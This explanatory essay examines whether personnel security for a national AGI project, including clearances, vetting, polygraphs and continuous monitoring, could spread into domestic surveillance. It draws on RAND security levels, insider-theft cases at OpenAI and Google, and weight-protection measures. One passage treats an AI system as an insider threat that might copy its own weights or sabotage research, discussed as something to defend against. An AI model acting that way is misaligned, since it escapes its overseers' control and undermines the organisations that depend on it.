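# Personnel security for a national AGI project and the risk of domestic surveillance

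## What is personnel security, and how could it lead to domestic surveillance?

Personnel security is how an organization decides whom to trust with secrets and checks that those people stay trustworthy. Governments apply it to intelligence officers, diplomats, weapons designers and the employees of contractors. The main tool is the security clearance, a government's formal decision that a person may have access to classified information. Before a government grants a clearance, investigators vet the applicant by looking into their background.

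Personnel security has come up in AI policy because some people expect, or want, governments to take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. A national AGI project is a state-led or state-controlled effort to build it, whether the government runs the project or private companies do the work under contract. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) studied the extreme version in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, in which the US government combines all AGI development in a single project under its direct control. This would not necessarily require buying the companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel firms to accept defense contracts and, read literally, direct computing hardware away from everyone else, though how far this would work in practice is debatable.

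A national AGI project would attract foreign spies, so its managers would want to know a lot about the people working on it. That scrutiny could spread to people outside the project. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, kept its own scientists under watch, and after the war the US government tested the loyalty of people who had no connection to the bomb.

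The United States had no publicly known national AGI project in early December 2026. The nearest federal program, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, uses AI to speed up scientific research (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The leading AI companies remain private firms and have signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

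### What a spy would be after

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, names two targets for theft in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One is the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. The file can run to terabytes, but whoever copies it can run the model without having paid for the research or computing that produced it. The other is the algorithmic secrets, unpublished ideas and training methods which a person can memorize and take out of the building. Aschenbrenner thought the secrets were the more urgent problem at the time. He estimated that getting them would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

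A company can keep a file on a machine with no internet connection and require two people to approve any access to it, but it can't put those controls on what an employee remembers. Aschenbrenner compares AI labs with quantitative trading firms, where several people told him they could destroy their firm's edge in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

Security officers call the general problem the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. A standard answer is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their own task requires. It can also reduce surveillance, since there is less reason to watch someone who doesn't know the secret. Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets in 2024, with almost no background checks. Probably only dozens of people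 at each lab needed to know in detail how a given breakthrough worked.

### Applicants, insiders and everyone else

"Surveillance" here can mean screening a job applicant, monitoring an employee or watching a stranger. These are quite different acts, and someone could reasonably accept one and object to another.

Applicants go through screening before they get access. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the standard US government check, which can take months or even years. Investigators examine criminal and financial records, may interview friends and family, and make some applicants take a polygraph test. The check is intrusive, but applicants know about it, have agreed to it and can withdraw.

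Monitoring continues while employees have access. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency began treating every employee as a possible risk. It required two authorized people to approve decisions about sensitive data, watched staff for abnormal behavior and ran independent audits. Employees who dislike these measures can still, in principle, quit.

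Domestic surveillance is a state's collection of information about people inside its borders whom it does not individually suspect of a crime. Taken literally, this definition includes people who apply for a security clearance, but they consent to the collection. The fear is that surveillance could spread to people who never had access to the project, who have not consented and may never find out.

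The three overlap, first of all in the clearance file. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says the government asks applicants about the people they talk to, their foreign contacts, and psychological details a blackmailer would want. Much of a clearance file is therefore about other people. These files are also worth stealing. Chinese state actors took 22 million of these records and could then spot CIA officers posing as diplomats, because the officers' names were missing from a database where real diplomats' names should have appeared. So even a vetting program that works as designed collects information about outsiders and stores it in one place.

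Loyalty screening means judging people by their beliefs, memberships and associations instead of their conduct. Officials can apply these criteria to applicants, employees or people with no connection to the project.

### The argument in five premises

The case that personnel security for an AGI project would end in domestic surveillance runs roughly as follows.

1. The project's secrets are worth a rival state's best efforts.
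2. People are a route to those secrets that technical controls cannot close.
3. Vetting and monitoring therefore reach into researchers' private lives.
4. The criteria drift from conduct to loyalty, and the regime grows from staff to their contacts, to contractors and to outsiders.
5. The result damages the political order that the project was supposed to defend.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people have argued for, and no single author defends all of it. Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, premise 4 is a historical analogy, and premise 5 combines analogy with a judgment about what a democracy can bear.

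The value of the secrets is partly a forecast, because it depends on whether AGI will give its owner a large advantage and whether a rival believes it will. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that the Chinese leadership was probably not yet convinced. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reject the idea that AGI will be a "wonder weapon". They expect the country that uses AGI most widely to benefit most, as with other general-purpose technologies, and they think that trying to lock up the knowledge will probably fail. If they are right, an all-out espionage campaign seems less likely, though states also steal many technologies that don't offer a decisive advantage.

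People leak secrets, and this is about as well established as anything in this field. The claim that companies cannot close this gap without the state is stronger, and the trading firms Aschenbrenner cites are some evidence against it, because they mostly keep their secrets without government help. The comparison is limited, though, because trading firms have to worry about rival firms, while an AGI project would have to worry about an intelligence service that can threaten an employee's relatives.

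The claim about private lives comes close to describing an ordinary background check, but how many researchers would face one is an open question. Sella Nevo, who led a report on protecting model weights at RAND, a research institute, told AI Frontiers that the strictest level of security would affect only small groups working directly on frontier models. He said most work in the labs does not need direct read access to the full weights. That would limit how many people are affected, but Nevo's limit is based on access to the weights, and it may well leave out people who know the algorithmic secrets.

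The case that personnel security could drift into domestic surveillance rests on what American officials did during and after the atomic project. One country's Cold War is weak evidence for a prediction about AI, but there is at least a plausible mechanism. A rule against copying files can be enforced by watching the files, but to enforce a rule against having the wrong friends, someone has to find out who the friends are, and then what they are like. Foreign ties would come up constantly in an AI project, since nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, by one measure that AI Frontiers cites.

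The hardest thing to estimate is how much this would damage the political order. Past loyalty programs provide examples of harm, but they can't show how much harm is tolerable or whether losing the secrets would be worse.

### The case for a government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He says he is describing what will happen whether or not people like it, but he also calls the project the only sane option. He thinks it could work without literal nationalization, through something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. He imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

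One reason is that he does not want a private chief executive to command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. Another is that he doubts startups would make good safety decisions under wartime pressure. But he says security would be reason enough by itself. Situational Awareness cites a security expert who thought that, even after a crash security program at a private company, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the odds below 10% would more or less require a government project, partly because a state has the legal power to impose intense vetting and threaten leakers with prison.

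Researchers would have to accept many restrictions. Aschenbrenner's list includes "extreme vetting", regular integrity tests, constant monitoring, rigid compartments, "reduced freedom to leave" and work inside a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling classified information. The limit on leaving is especially important because the ability to quit is much of what makes monitoring at work acceptable.

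These restrictions apply to project staff. Aschenbrenner relies on the constitution, the courts and democratic habits to keep the government itself in check, and he considers these far better tested than the special governance structures of AI labs. He adds in a footnote that key officials should need Senate confirmation, since Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects to calling the forecast "descriptive". It argues that the forecast is performative, meaning that describing AGI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. This is hard to test because, although officials began to use similar language within months, they may have done so without Aschenbrenner's influence.

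The clearest example is the first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The Commission advises Congress and asked lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The commissioners unanimously approved the report containing this recommendation (Cleveland, 2024, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*). Their definition of AGI is a little odd because it sets two different thresholds, requiring systems to be "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and also to beat the sharpest minds at every task.

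Under the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal, Congress would give the executive broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which puts a program's orders at the front of the queue. The Commission invoked the urgency of the Manhattan Project but did not mention clearances, vetting or who would be allowed to work on the project. A year later, its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a different proposal, to create a single agency to deal with the evasion of export controls and sanctions. The government has since taken smaller steps. For example, a presidential memo tells officials to work with willing companies to protect models from theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

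### How far *The Manhattan Trap* relies on personnel security

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race of this kind would be self-defeating. It concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. For the sake of argument, the paper accepts what advocates of racing assume, that the first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. On those assumptions, a rival facing permanent subordination has good reason to attack or steal before the project finishes. A technology that advances that quickly is also the hardest to keep under control. And the few people who control it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

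They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better bet for a state that thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance its rival will hold back too, so they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

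Katzke and Futerman say little about personnel security. They mention surveillance as a way to protect the project only once, listing "air-gapping and intense surveillance" as extreme security measures, and object that such measures cost a lot and may put off the best researchers. They also call human intelligence a persistent vulnerability, through error, ideology, bribery or extortion, and point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. This supports the premise that spies can get in through a project's staff, but Katzke and Futerman use it to argue that security would probably fail, and that if it succeeded, rivals might turn to force.

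Their section on liberal democracy attributes the threat to concentrated control of ASI, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed, and to a project that moves fast, in secret and without public input. It does not mention vetting, clearances, loyalty screening or surveillance of citizens. A shorter version, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), comes slightly closer to personnel security by blaming the missing oversight partly on the "security requirements of a crash program". But it still attributes the harm to secrecy, and the surveillance of researchers it mentions is a rival power tracking their movements. Chessen and Martell similarly argue that a secret, centralized project would put power in few hands and make the public suspicious, so they would prefer an open program modeled on the Apollo moon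 landings.

Katzke and Futerman write that AI scientists' views about building ASI keep changing, which makes security harder to predict. This points toward the surveillance argument, though they don't develop it. If they're right, a security officer has a reason to keep track of what researchers think, which is how loyalty screening starts. Loyalty screening would also hurt the solution they prefer, because they count whistleblowing among the ways to verify that no state is secretly building ASI, and a project that selects for loyalty will tend to have fewer whistleblowers.

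Katzke and Futerman conclude that a national project would damage democracy, but their argument rests on who would control the AGI. Aschenbrenner accepts the premises about valuable secrets, human leaks and intrusive vetting, and treats them as reasons to build the project. Neither source argues that the screening would shift from judging conduct to judging loyalty, or spread from staff to the public. That premise, and the path from it to a damaged democracy, are reconstructed parts of the argument, and support for them has to come from the historical record.

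## Does protecting an AGI project's secrets require watching its people?

The first two premises are that a rival state would do its utmost to get the secrets and that technical controls can't stop people from leaking them. Neither depends on Cold War history. Security researchers have studied both since 2024, and federal prosecutors have brought cases against engineers at OpenAI and Google. How much a project needs to watch its people to counter the threat depends mostly on whether the secret is a file or an idea.

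### RAND's five security levels

Most of the discussion uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary with the same title from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably keep out.

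| Level | Attacker the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL3, two levels below the top, is the first level to cover insider threats. A dishonest employee acting alone is a smaller problem than a state that can recruit employees and attack the computers at the same time. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Labs don't publish their security levels.

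Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the fullest description of the SL5 attacker in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft by a nonprofit task force that works with security staff from the labs. They imagine the equivalent of 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. A state backs them with infrastructure and access it has built up over decades. AI Frontiers adds that the attacker's spymasters could be recruiting agents at every level of the organization while its hackers attacked the network. Even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection, since Thiergart and colleagues define it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

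Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, thinks a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5 only if it were important enough that it had to withstand a state's top-priority operations. AI Frontiers corrected an article in which an editing error had him saying that any such project would need it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating AI research completely, whose model would be worth more for building its successors than for serving customers. A rival would have good reason to make stealing that model a priority. It's much less obvious that a state would spend $1 billion to steal a chatbot that its own companies could match within a year.

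*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Their testimony supports the claim that China wants American technology in general, which few people dispute, but it isn't evidence of how much China would spend on one lab.

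The SL5 draft is mostly about networks, buildings, chips and suppliers. Its personnel measures sort staff into five tiers by what they can access. People in the higher tiers would face deeper vetting and closer monitoring on sensitive systems, and some would accept restrictions after they leave. Only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they would have to go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues consider this about the best that private companies can do without government clearances, but they list whether it is good enough as an open question.

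### The OpenAI and Google cases

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes a criminal complaint alleging that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco around September 28, 2026. OpenAI staff found the device on September 30, and the FBI arrested him on October 9. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, strategy and dealings with the government, in meetings Alfozan had no authority to attend.

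Prosecutors have charged the OpenAI employee with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, but not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the maximum sentence is five years and that OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that he pleaded not guilty in November and that his trial should begin in January 2027 (*交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释*, 2026).

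Officials have described the case in broader terms than those of the charge. In the Justice Department's announcement, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the case underscored why winning the "super intelligence race" was a matter of national security. So far the public evidence of a foreign state's involvement looks thin. In October prosecutors pointed to Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and the judge held him without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

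On November 24 the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays both filings from CNBC). By December 3 they wanted the judge to revoke the bond (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

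In the Google case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. An FBI official called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded to a personal account more than two thousand confidential pages about the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.

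The former Google engineer's conviction for economic espionage lasted less than seven months. The crime requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not show this and threw out all seven espionage counts, but he let the seven theft counts stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

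On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

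The Ding case proves that an insider at a leading AI company can take valuable secrets. In neither case has anyone proved that a state directed the insider, but that may only be because competent spies are harder to catch. Two cases are also too few to show how common insider theft or state involvement is.

Investigators also relied on ordinary evidence. OpenAI's security team found the recorder by sweeping the room, and office cameras had filmed Alfozan nearby. Ding's copying went through Google's own network. Google detected it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but did not get its secrets back. None of this required investigating an engineer's friendships or opinions. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls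 on employee access, which are very different from loyalty investigations. But these are the cases that people noticed, and an employee who describes a training method to a friend at a rival company leaves no recorder or upload log to find.

### How technology can protect the weights

Weights are easier to guard because they are big. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the only channel out of the secure area carries at most 1 gigabyte a day. Copying them all would take about 2,000 days, or five and a half years, even for someone who had the channel to themselves. The cap works regardless of whether the user is loyal, bribed or frightened.

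Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the model's weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that each sit inside a single building and run only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to prevent theft even if every other defense fails. Data too large for that limit would have to leave on encrypted storage devices, and two people would have to approve any critical operation involving the model.

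They would also rely on confidential computing, which processes data inside a sealed part of a chip that the rest of the machine can't read. The weights arrive encrypted, the chip decrypts them internally, and it encrypts whatever it sends out. An administrator could then maintain the machine without being able to read the model. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial chips don't fully meet their requirements, and new hardware features take years to develop, so a project that wanted this protection would have to ask for it early.

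The cap would make it hard to offer a model to the public. A gigabyte holds roughly 170 million English words, which is a lot for a research team, but a chatbot with ten million users would use it up at 17 words each. The cap could also make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites. A secret national project that used its model only inside its own facilities could probably accept these limits more easily than a company that sells access to the public.

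Some people would still have to be trusted, because somebody maintains the chips, signs the code and could raise the cap. Technology mainly makes that group smaller and stops its members from acting alone. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one employee in a thousand would steal for a rival, and that each decides independently. If 1,000 people can each copy the weights on their own, the chance that at least one would steal them is 63%. With 50 people, it is about 5%. If copying requires two of those 50 to act together, the chance that the group contains at least two thieves is about 0.1%, and they would still have to find each other.

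Real insiders aren't independent, since a foreign service could recruit several people in the same office. The direction of the result is still right, and it doesn't depend on knowing anything about the 50 people's private lives.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Those controls do little to protect ideas. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes each, the 2,000 pages Ding took would total only 200 megabytes, a fifth of one day's allowance in the example above. An algorithmic secret can be smaller still, perhaps a single sentence about which training method works.

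*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the RAND scale to this problem. It lists 44 ways to obtain such insights, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts consulted for the paper considered human spying, and other risks from weak personnel and procedures, highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. This is fairly strong support for the claim that technology can't stop secrets from getting out through people, at least when the secrets are ideas. However, it is expert judgment and doesn't measure how often such leaks happen.

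Their main remedy is compartmentalization. The same arithmetic applies as before, except that two-person approval doesn't help, because one person who knows an idea can give it away. With the made-up rate of one thief per thousand employees, cutting the number who know a secret from 1,000 to 50 lowers the chance of a thief among them from 63% to about 5%. To lower it further, the project would have to share the idea with even fewer people, or choose and watch those 50 more carefully. Compartments also hinder research, because people who don't know about each other's results can't combine them.

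Many leaks are accidental. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk as a major risk. A background check won't do much to stop a loyal researcher from talking too much. Training might help, and so would limiting what each researcher knows.

Deterrence is another option, but Ding's sentence isn't very frightening compared with what a rival company might pay. Prosecutors also had his uploads as evidence, and it would be harder to prove that someone had passed on secrets in conversation.

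How much monitoring intrudes on researchers' privacy depends heavily on the kind of secret. A security team can protect model weights by watching computers, but to catch someone passing on an idea, it has to know whom researchers talk to and probably where they travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their top two security levels to include government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and think some of this might be impossible without government help. Their lowest two levels are close to normal good practice. The third adds measures such as a formal insider-threat program, which a company could run without drastically changing how it operates.

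The security levels describe what each degree of protection would take, with no recommendation that any lab reach the top one. An organization could reasonably choose to protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. It would then need far less surveillance than if it tried to protect everything at level 5, but it would have to accept that a determined state could probably get the ideas.

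### How long does an algorithmic secret stay valuable?

Watching someone for ten years makes little sense if the idea it protects will be widely known within a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. This gives a rough estimate of how long a secret stays useful. If an idea makes training *g* times more efficient, a rival without it will need about 8 × log₂(*g*) months to get the same gain from other improvements.

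An idea that halves the computing needed to train a model is then worth about eight months. Aschenbrenner thought the labs' secrets were worth a tenfold increase in computing, which is equivalent to about 27 months. The same rate makes the slow leak of weights look harmless, because after 2,000 days a rival could train an equally good model with about a 300th of the original computing.

These figures could be too low. They come from years when researchers published many of their best methods, and a rival that has to rediscover everything would move more slowly. A rival can also combine a stolen idea with its own discoveries, so the idea doesn't become worthless as soon as someone catches up. But if AI speeds up AI research, ideas will become outdated sooner, though a lead of a few months may also matter more.

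Secrets also get out without spies. Researchers publish, and when they change jobs they take with them what they learned about what worked and what didn't. California, where several leading labs are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The post-employment restrictions that Thiergart and colleagues propose would have to take that into account.

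Rivals may also discover a secret independently, which is hard to tell apart from copying. OpenAI released an early version of its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. About four months later, DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its own reasoning model, R1, and published its method. If DeepSeek worked out the method independently, that would suggest such secrets last only a few months. But AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek built R1 through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of OpenAI's model. If so, DeepSeek may not have needed a spy or a discovery of its own, and watching OpenAI's staff would not have stopped it.

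### Should people or machines come first?

Several groups of security researchers rank insiders among the top threats. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) name two main threats from models that companies use internally, one of which is that employees or contractors will steal, misuse or tamper with the models. They want companies to tell regulators confidentially how they vet staff and how many people have each kind of access. They also point out that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats.

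The other threat Thiergart and colleagues name is the AI system itself, which might copy its own weights or sabotage research. They call this a distinct kind of insider threat and say that defenses against it largely overlap with defenses against states. This overlap is a good argument for spending on technical controls first. A limit on outgoing data works against both a dishonest engineer and a misbehaving model, but a background check helps only with the engineer.

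For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth. Personnel vetting was on the longer list but missed the top ten for importance. The group was small, and the paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs and could profit from several of the recommendations.

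Asher Brass-Gershovich, Rachel Steratore and Sella Nevo worked on both the study that stresses human leaks and the one that ranks hardware above vetting, so the two studies don't really represent opposing camps. They are consistent if hardware is the better investment for protecting weights and for security overall, but can't protect ideas.

Chessen and Martell share a more basic objection, that the secrets will get out anyway. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is not yet a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If rivals can learn most of what they want from a product on sale, strict surveillance of its developers protects very little. The objection is weaker for a project that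 never releases its model.

Vetting can be worthwhile even if it only delays a leak, but the doubters have shown that a project should weigh its burdens against months of advantage, not a permanent lead. Government background checks are so slow that some secrets might be out of date before the person guarding them had a clearance. But a successful project would keep producing new secrets, so its managers would always have a reason to keep watching the same people.

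## What would researchers have to submit to?

The US government already monitors people with security clearances throughout their careers, and a national AGI project would probably use the same system. In early fiscal 2026, about 5.5 million people were eligible to see classified information, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. Between 2.2 and 2.4 million of them had jobs that gave them access. These Pentagon figures leave out the NSA and three other intelligence agencies, and they include some people who have left their jobs but remain eligible. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) gives a government-wide count for 2019 of 4.2 million eligible people, 1.3 million of them with Top Secret clearances.

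Wen, a hypothetical researcher, was born in China, came to California for her doctorate and later became a US citizen. Her parents and brother live in Chengdu. A national AGI project has offered her a job that requires a Top Secret clearance. She can't apply for one on her own because, according to a RAND guide, the process starts with a job offer and a sponsor. With rare exceptions, she also has to be a citizen, so a colleague with the same history but only a green card would normally be ineligible.

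### The questionnaire

Wen first fills out Standard Form 86, the Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016). She lists her homes and jobs from the past ten years, names people who can confirm them, and answers questions about her debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. She also signs releases that let investigators collect records about her.

Next, Wen lists her family. The form covers 16 types of relative, according to *'Bound by Affection, Influence, or Obligation'*, a post on a job site for cleared workers. For relatives abroad, she gives their addresses and employers, how often she talks to them, and any ties they have to a foreign government. Grandparents aren't among the 16 types, but if Wen is close to a grandmother in China, she would have to name her under the next question.

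That question covers close or continuing contact with foreigners over the past seven years. ClearanceJobs' *Reporting Foreign Contacts* (2018) gives the wording, which includes anyone tied to Wen, her spouse or her live-in partner by "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". A former adviser in Beijing she still writes papers with would probably count, but someone she met once at a conference probably wouldn't.

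Wen has good reason to name people when in doubt. She could lose her clearance for leaving out a contact, while naming too many carries no comparable penalty. In a hypothetical project that hired 500 people who each named 20 others, the project would hold details on up to 10,000 people who had never applied for a clearance. In a breach the government disclosed in 2015, Chinese hackers stole records that included about 1.8 million people who weren't applicants, mostly applicants' spouses and partners.

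The Personnel Vetting Questionnaire is slowly replacing the old form. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that officials collected just over 300 of the new questionnaires in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and want to use the questionnaire for all vetting by September 2027. According to ClearanceJobs, the new form still covers foreign contacts and psychological health, but applicants now report marijuana use from the past 90 days instead of the past seven years.

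### Interviews and the thirteen guidelines

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of federal background investigations, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). It carried out about 142,800 Top Secret and 426,400 Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis* (2026).

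An investigator would interview Wen and then talk to her colleagues, neighbors and references, who may suggest other people to ask. All of them would learn that the government is looking into her, and what they say about her can end up in her file. The investigator couldn't easily interview her family in Chengdu, and would have to rely on government records and Wen's own account of them.

DCSA has started to use AI for parts of this work. An official describes using it for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That could shorten Wen's wait, but it would also make it cheaper to investigate more people.

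The government has generally kept investigation files for 16 years, or for 25 if the investigation found serious problems. Details about Wen's mother could therefore stay on record long after Wen left the project.

An official called an adjudicator then judges the file against the thirteen guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in June 2017. Three concern allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Seven cover sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and crime. The last three cover handling protected information, outside activities and the use of computers.

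The concern about Wen is foreign influence, since Chinese officials could threaten her parents to pressure her. That concern can arise even if she has done nothing wrong and nobody doubts her loyalty. The adjudicator weighs how close she is to her parents, what they do for a living and how strong her ties to the United States are, and should resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

Judging Wen partly by her associations comes uncomfortably close to loyalty screening, although the adjudicator wants to know how someone could pressure her and has no need to ask about her politics. But her parents are in Chengdu, and she can't change that the way she could correct bad conduct or pay off a debt.

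### The polygraph and the wait

Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, also require a polygraph test. The examiner records Wen's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while asking about espionage, leaks and unreported foreign contacts. A broader version adds questions about crime, drugs and lies on the questionnaire. Scientists dispute how well these tests detect lies, but examiners also use them to draw out admissions, which may involve friends or relatives. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, so an AI lab probably couldn't test its staff this way without the government.

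A contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, ClearanceJobs reports. That includes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. Wen could miss a whole round of new research while she waits.

She might not have to wait for the final decision before starting work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people begin after a preliminary check, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting early doesn't help much if her job consists entirely of reading secrets, since she could be allowed into the building without being allowed to see the research.

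It's hard to say whether the system is getting faster. The council reports that Top Secret and other high-risk investigations have sped up since 2025, while GAO found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance grew from fiscal 2022 to 2025. Both could be right, because they cover different periods and the investigation is only one part of the wait. But in its earlier audit GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed for 2024 was inaccurate, so small reported improvements are weak evidence that the system is getting faster.

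### Life with a clearance

Under the old system, investigators would have looked at Wen again every few years. DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting, which automatically checks cleared people's records on an ongoing basis for such things as arrests, debts, suspicious transactions and foreign travel. DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026) also requires contractors' staff to submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level.

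About 984,000 contractor employees are in the program, roughly a quarter of those in DCSA's system, according to ClearanceJobs. Alerts still come in about people who have changed employers or left trusted jobs. Someone has to work out whether each alert matters, and the number of cases awaiting that kind of follow-up rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Industry representatives complain that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to another project and that there is no deadline for resolving it.

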